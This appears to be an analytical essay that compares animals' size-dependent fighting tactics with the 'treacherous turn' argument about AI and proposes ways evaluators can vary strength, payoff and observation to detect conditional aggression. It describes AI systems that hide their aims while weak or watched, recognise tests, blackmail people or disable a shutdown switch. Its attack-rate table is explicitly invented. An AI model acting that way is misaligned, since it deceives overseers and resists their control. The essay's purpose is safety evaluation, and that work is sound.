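A small male giraffe weevil sneaks past larger males but readily fights rivals of his own size. An observer who saw him only beside larger males could easily conclude that he had no rule for fighting.

A weak agent's good behaviour also doesn't show what it would do if it were strong. In a 2014 passage quoted in *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers the idea of keeping an AI system in a controlled environment and releasing it only if it behaves cooperatively. He objects that an unfriendly system has as much reason as a friendly one to behave well there, since behaving well gets it released. The unfriendly system would reveal its aims only once humans could no longer stop it, a change Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

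In the forecast *AI 2027*, for example, a superintelligent system waits until its makers believe they have aligned it, and later kills nearly everyone when people get in its way. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with this scenario as an example of the predictions he doubts.

*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives several reasons why behaviour might change at a certain level of capability. For example, a weak agent may get more of what it wants through trade, and a strong one by force. This closely resembles status-dependent tactics, because the same rule produces cooperation below a switchpoint and conflict above it. The agent's goals do not change, and it need not have deceived anyone.

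In Bostrom's argument, the weak agent also behaves well in order to mislead the people watching it. A sneaking beetle avoids the guard, and a female-mimicking sunfish deceives the male whose nest he enters, but neither does so in order to be allowed to grow stronger. Neither needs to understand what the guard believes, whereas Bostrom's agent has to know that people are judging it, predict what they will do and accept short-term losses for a later gain.

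If an agent merely follows a rule such as "attack when likely to win", giving it a convincing advantage in a simulation should reveal the rule, but an agent that is deliberately concealing its aims may recognise the simulation and continue to behave well. Concealment doesn't always require foresight, however. Muehlhauser describes simulated organisms that evolved to behave differently in a test environment because the ones that did survived the test.

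Banded mongooses switch tactics in both directions, but Bostrom's scenario describes no switch back, because the agent acts only when it expects to remain in control.

### Where the comparison with animals fails

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who says that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate, and that AI agents can acquire the will to survive. Boudry thinks such warnings project the results of natural selection onto machines it did not produce. The same objection applies to comparing trained agents with animals that use alternative tactics.

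A hornless male beetle inherits a rule for growing horns if he gets large enough. Some of his male ancestors were probably large and others small, and those whose development suited their size left more offspring. Selection has therefore shaped the rule both above and below the size threshold, so we can predict what a small male would have done if he had eaten more.

An agent may have no such history. Suppose it is trained only on conflicts in which it has at most a 40% chance of winning, and that attacking increases its expected reward only above 50%. The policies "never attack", "attack above 50%" and "attack above 90%" all produce the same behaviour during training and receive the same reward, so reward alone does not favour any of them. What the agent does with an 80% chance of winning depends on how it generalises from training to situations it has not met.

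A small male's sneaking is compatible with his having a rule for fighting, and we know enough about his species to think he probably has one. We usually lack that knowledge about an agent trained only while weak, which weakens the worrying inference that it would attack when strong. It might, but it might also remain cooperative out of habit or behave incompetently. In Melting Pot, some agents behaved incompetently when they joined unfamiliar aggressors, scoring far below what was achievable.

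The reassuring inference is also less reliable. Designers may have arranged things so that an agent gains nothing by attacking when it is strong, but an agent that never experienced this in training may attack anyway and end up worse off. An animal can make the same mistake when its surroundings change faster than its rule can evolve, but its rule at least suited the conditions its ancestors met.

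Language models complicate this further because their training text includes stories of tyrants, generous rulers and fictional machines that turn on their makers. A model can generalise from these examples of how the strong behave even if no developer has trained it to act from strength, but its behaviour won't necessarily follow the payoffs. Boudry attributes the blackmail in Anthropic's tests to this kind of imitation. He still considers a model's ability to play a deceiver reason enough not to give today's agents unrestricted access to emails and bank accounts.

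Agents also need not compete to reproduce. Boudry likens AI development to domestication, in which people choose which animals breed and favour friendliness and obedience. He was responding to Dan Hendrycks's argument that the race between developers already subjects AI systems to natural selection. Domestication seems the better description as long as people decide which systems to keep and copy. Boudry and Pinker both accept that the situation would be different if AI systems competed without supervision to survive and multiply, and Boudry thinks self-replicating AI should probably be banned.

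Agents can learn aggression without competing to reproduce, since the agents in Gathering left no offspring. Domestication selects only for behaviour that the breeder can see. If a breeder keeps the calmest dogs but only watches them beside larger ones, he learns little about how they treat smaller dogs. Similarly, developers who reward cooperation only while an agent is weak learn little about how it will behave when it is strong.

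Developers have an advantage over natural selection because they can choose the situations in which an agent trains. They could place it in simulated positions of strength and reward restraint there, so that its behaviour when strong would not depend entirely on generalisation. Some uncertainty would remain, because the agent might distinguish simulated power from real power.

### What an evaluator should vary

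Testing an agent many times in the same situation gives a more precise estimate of how often it attacks there. To find out why it attacks, an evaluator has to change one condition at a time. The main conditions to vary are the agent's strength relative to its rival, what it would gain by winning, and how long it has gone without a conflict.

Suppose that an agent shares a computing budget with a rival and can try to seize the rival's share. In the weak position it has a 20% chance of success, and in the strong position it has a 90% chance. The evaluator also includes cases in which the rival's share is useless to the agent, and varies the number of quiet rounds before the decision. A quiet round is one in which nobody tries to seize anything. Three agents might produce these invented rates of attack, each from 200 trials:

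| Situation | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, useful share, 5 quiet rounds | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Strong, useful share, 5 quiet rounds | 4% | 41% | 5% |
| Strong, useless share, 5 quiet rounds | 3% | 2% | 4% |
| Weak, useful share, 100 quiet rounds | 2% | 3% | 35% |
| Weak, useless share, 100 quiet rounds | 3% | 2% | 33% |

The agents are indistinguishable in the first situation. Agent A's attack rate hardly changes in the others, which favours a fixed, low disposition to attack. Agent B attacks often only when it is strong and has something to gain, as expected from a conditional policy. Agent C attacks more readily after a long quiet period, even when it is weak and gains nothing, which favours a persistent drive.

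The last situation is important for interpreting agent C. After a long quiet period, an agent might infer that its rival has stopped defending itself, and a conditional policy could then produce more attacks. That explanation works poorly when the share is useless. The evaluator should also check whether agent C becomes less likely to attack immediately after an attack, successful or not, and then gradually more likely to attack again. An agent that carries nothing from one decision to the next cannot show this pattern, so the test matters mainly for agents with long records or memories of earlier events.

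Testing agent B only from a weak position would lead to bad predictions. Suppose it makes 10,000 such decisions in deployment, 1,000 of them from a strong position with something to gain and the rest from a weak one. Applying the 3% rate to every decision predicts 300 attacks. The rates in the table predict 680, with 270 from the weak position and 410 from the strong one. More trials in the weak position would not correct the error.

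An evaluator could just as easily overestimate the number of attacks. One who tested agent B only from the strong position with a useful share would predict about 4,100, six times too many. The attack rate in a single scenario, whether alarming or harmless, therefore does not establish whether an agent has a general tendency to attack.

Agent A may be reliably peaceful, or it may have recognised every situation as a test. To help tell which, the evaluator can vary how realistic the situation seems and whether the agent appears to be watched. If attacks become more common when the agent believes that nobody is watching, its restraint depended on being watched. If they do not, the evaluator can be more confident that the agent is peaceful, though it may still suspect a test. Repeating the trials with different wording would also help show whether the agent is responding to a familiar story.

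Even a well-designed set of tests covers a limited range of strength. Suppose an evaluator gives Omohundro's chess robot a 20%, then 50%, then 80% chance of success if it tries to disable its switch. The robot will leave the switch alone every time because its switchpoint is about 92%, but it would try to disable the switch at 95%.
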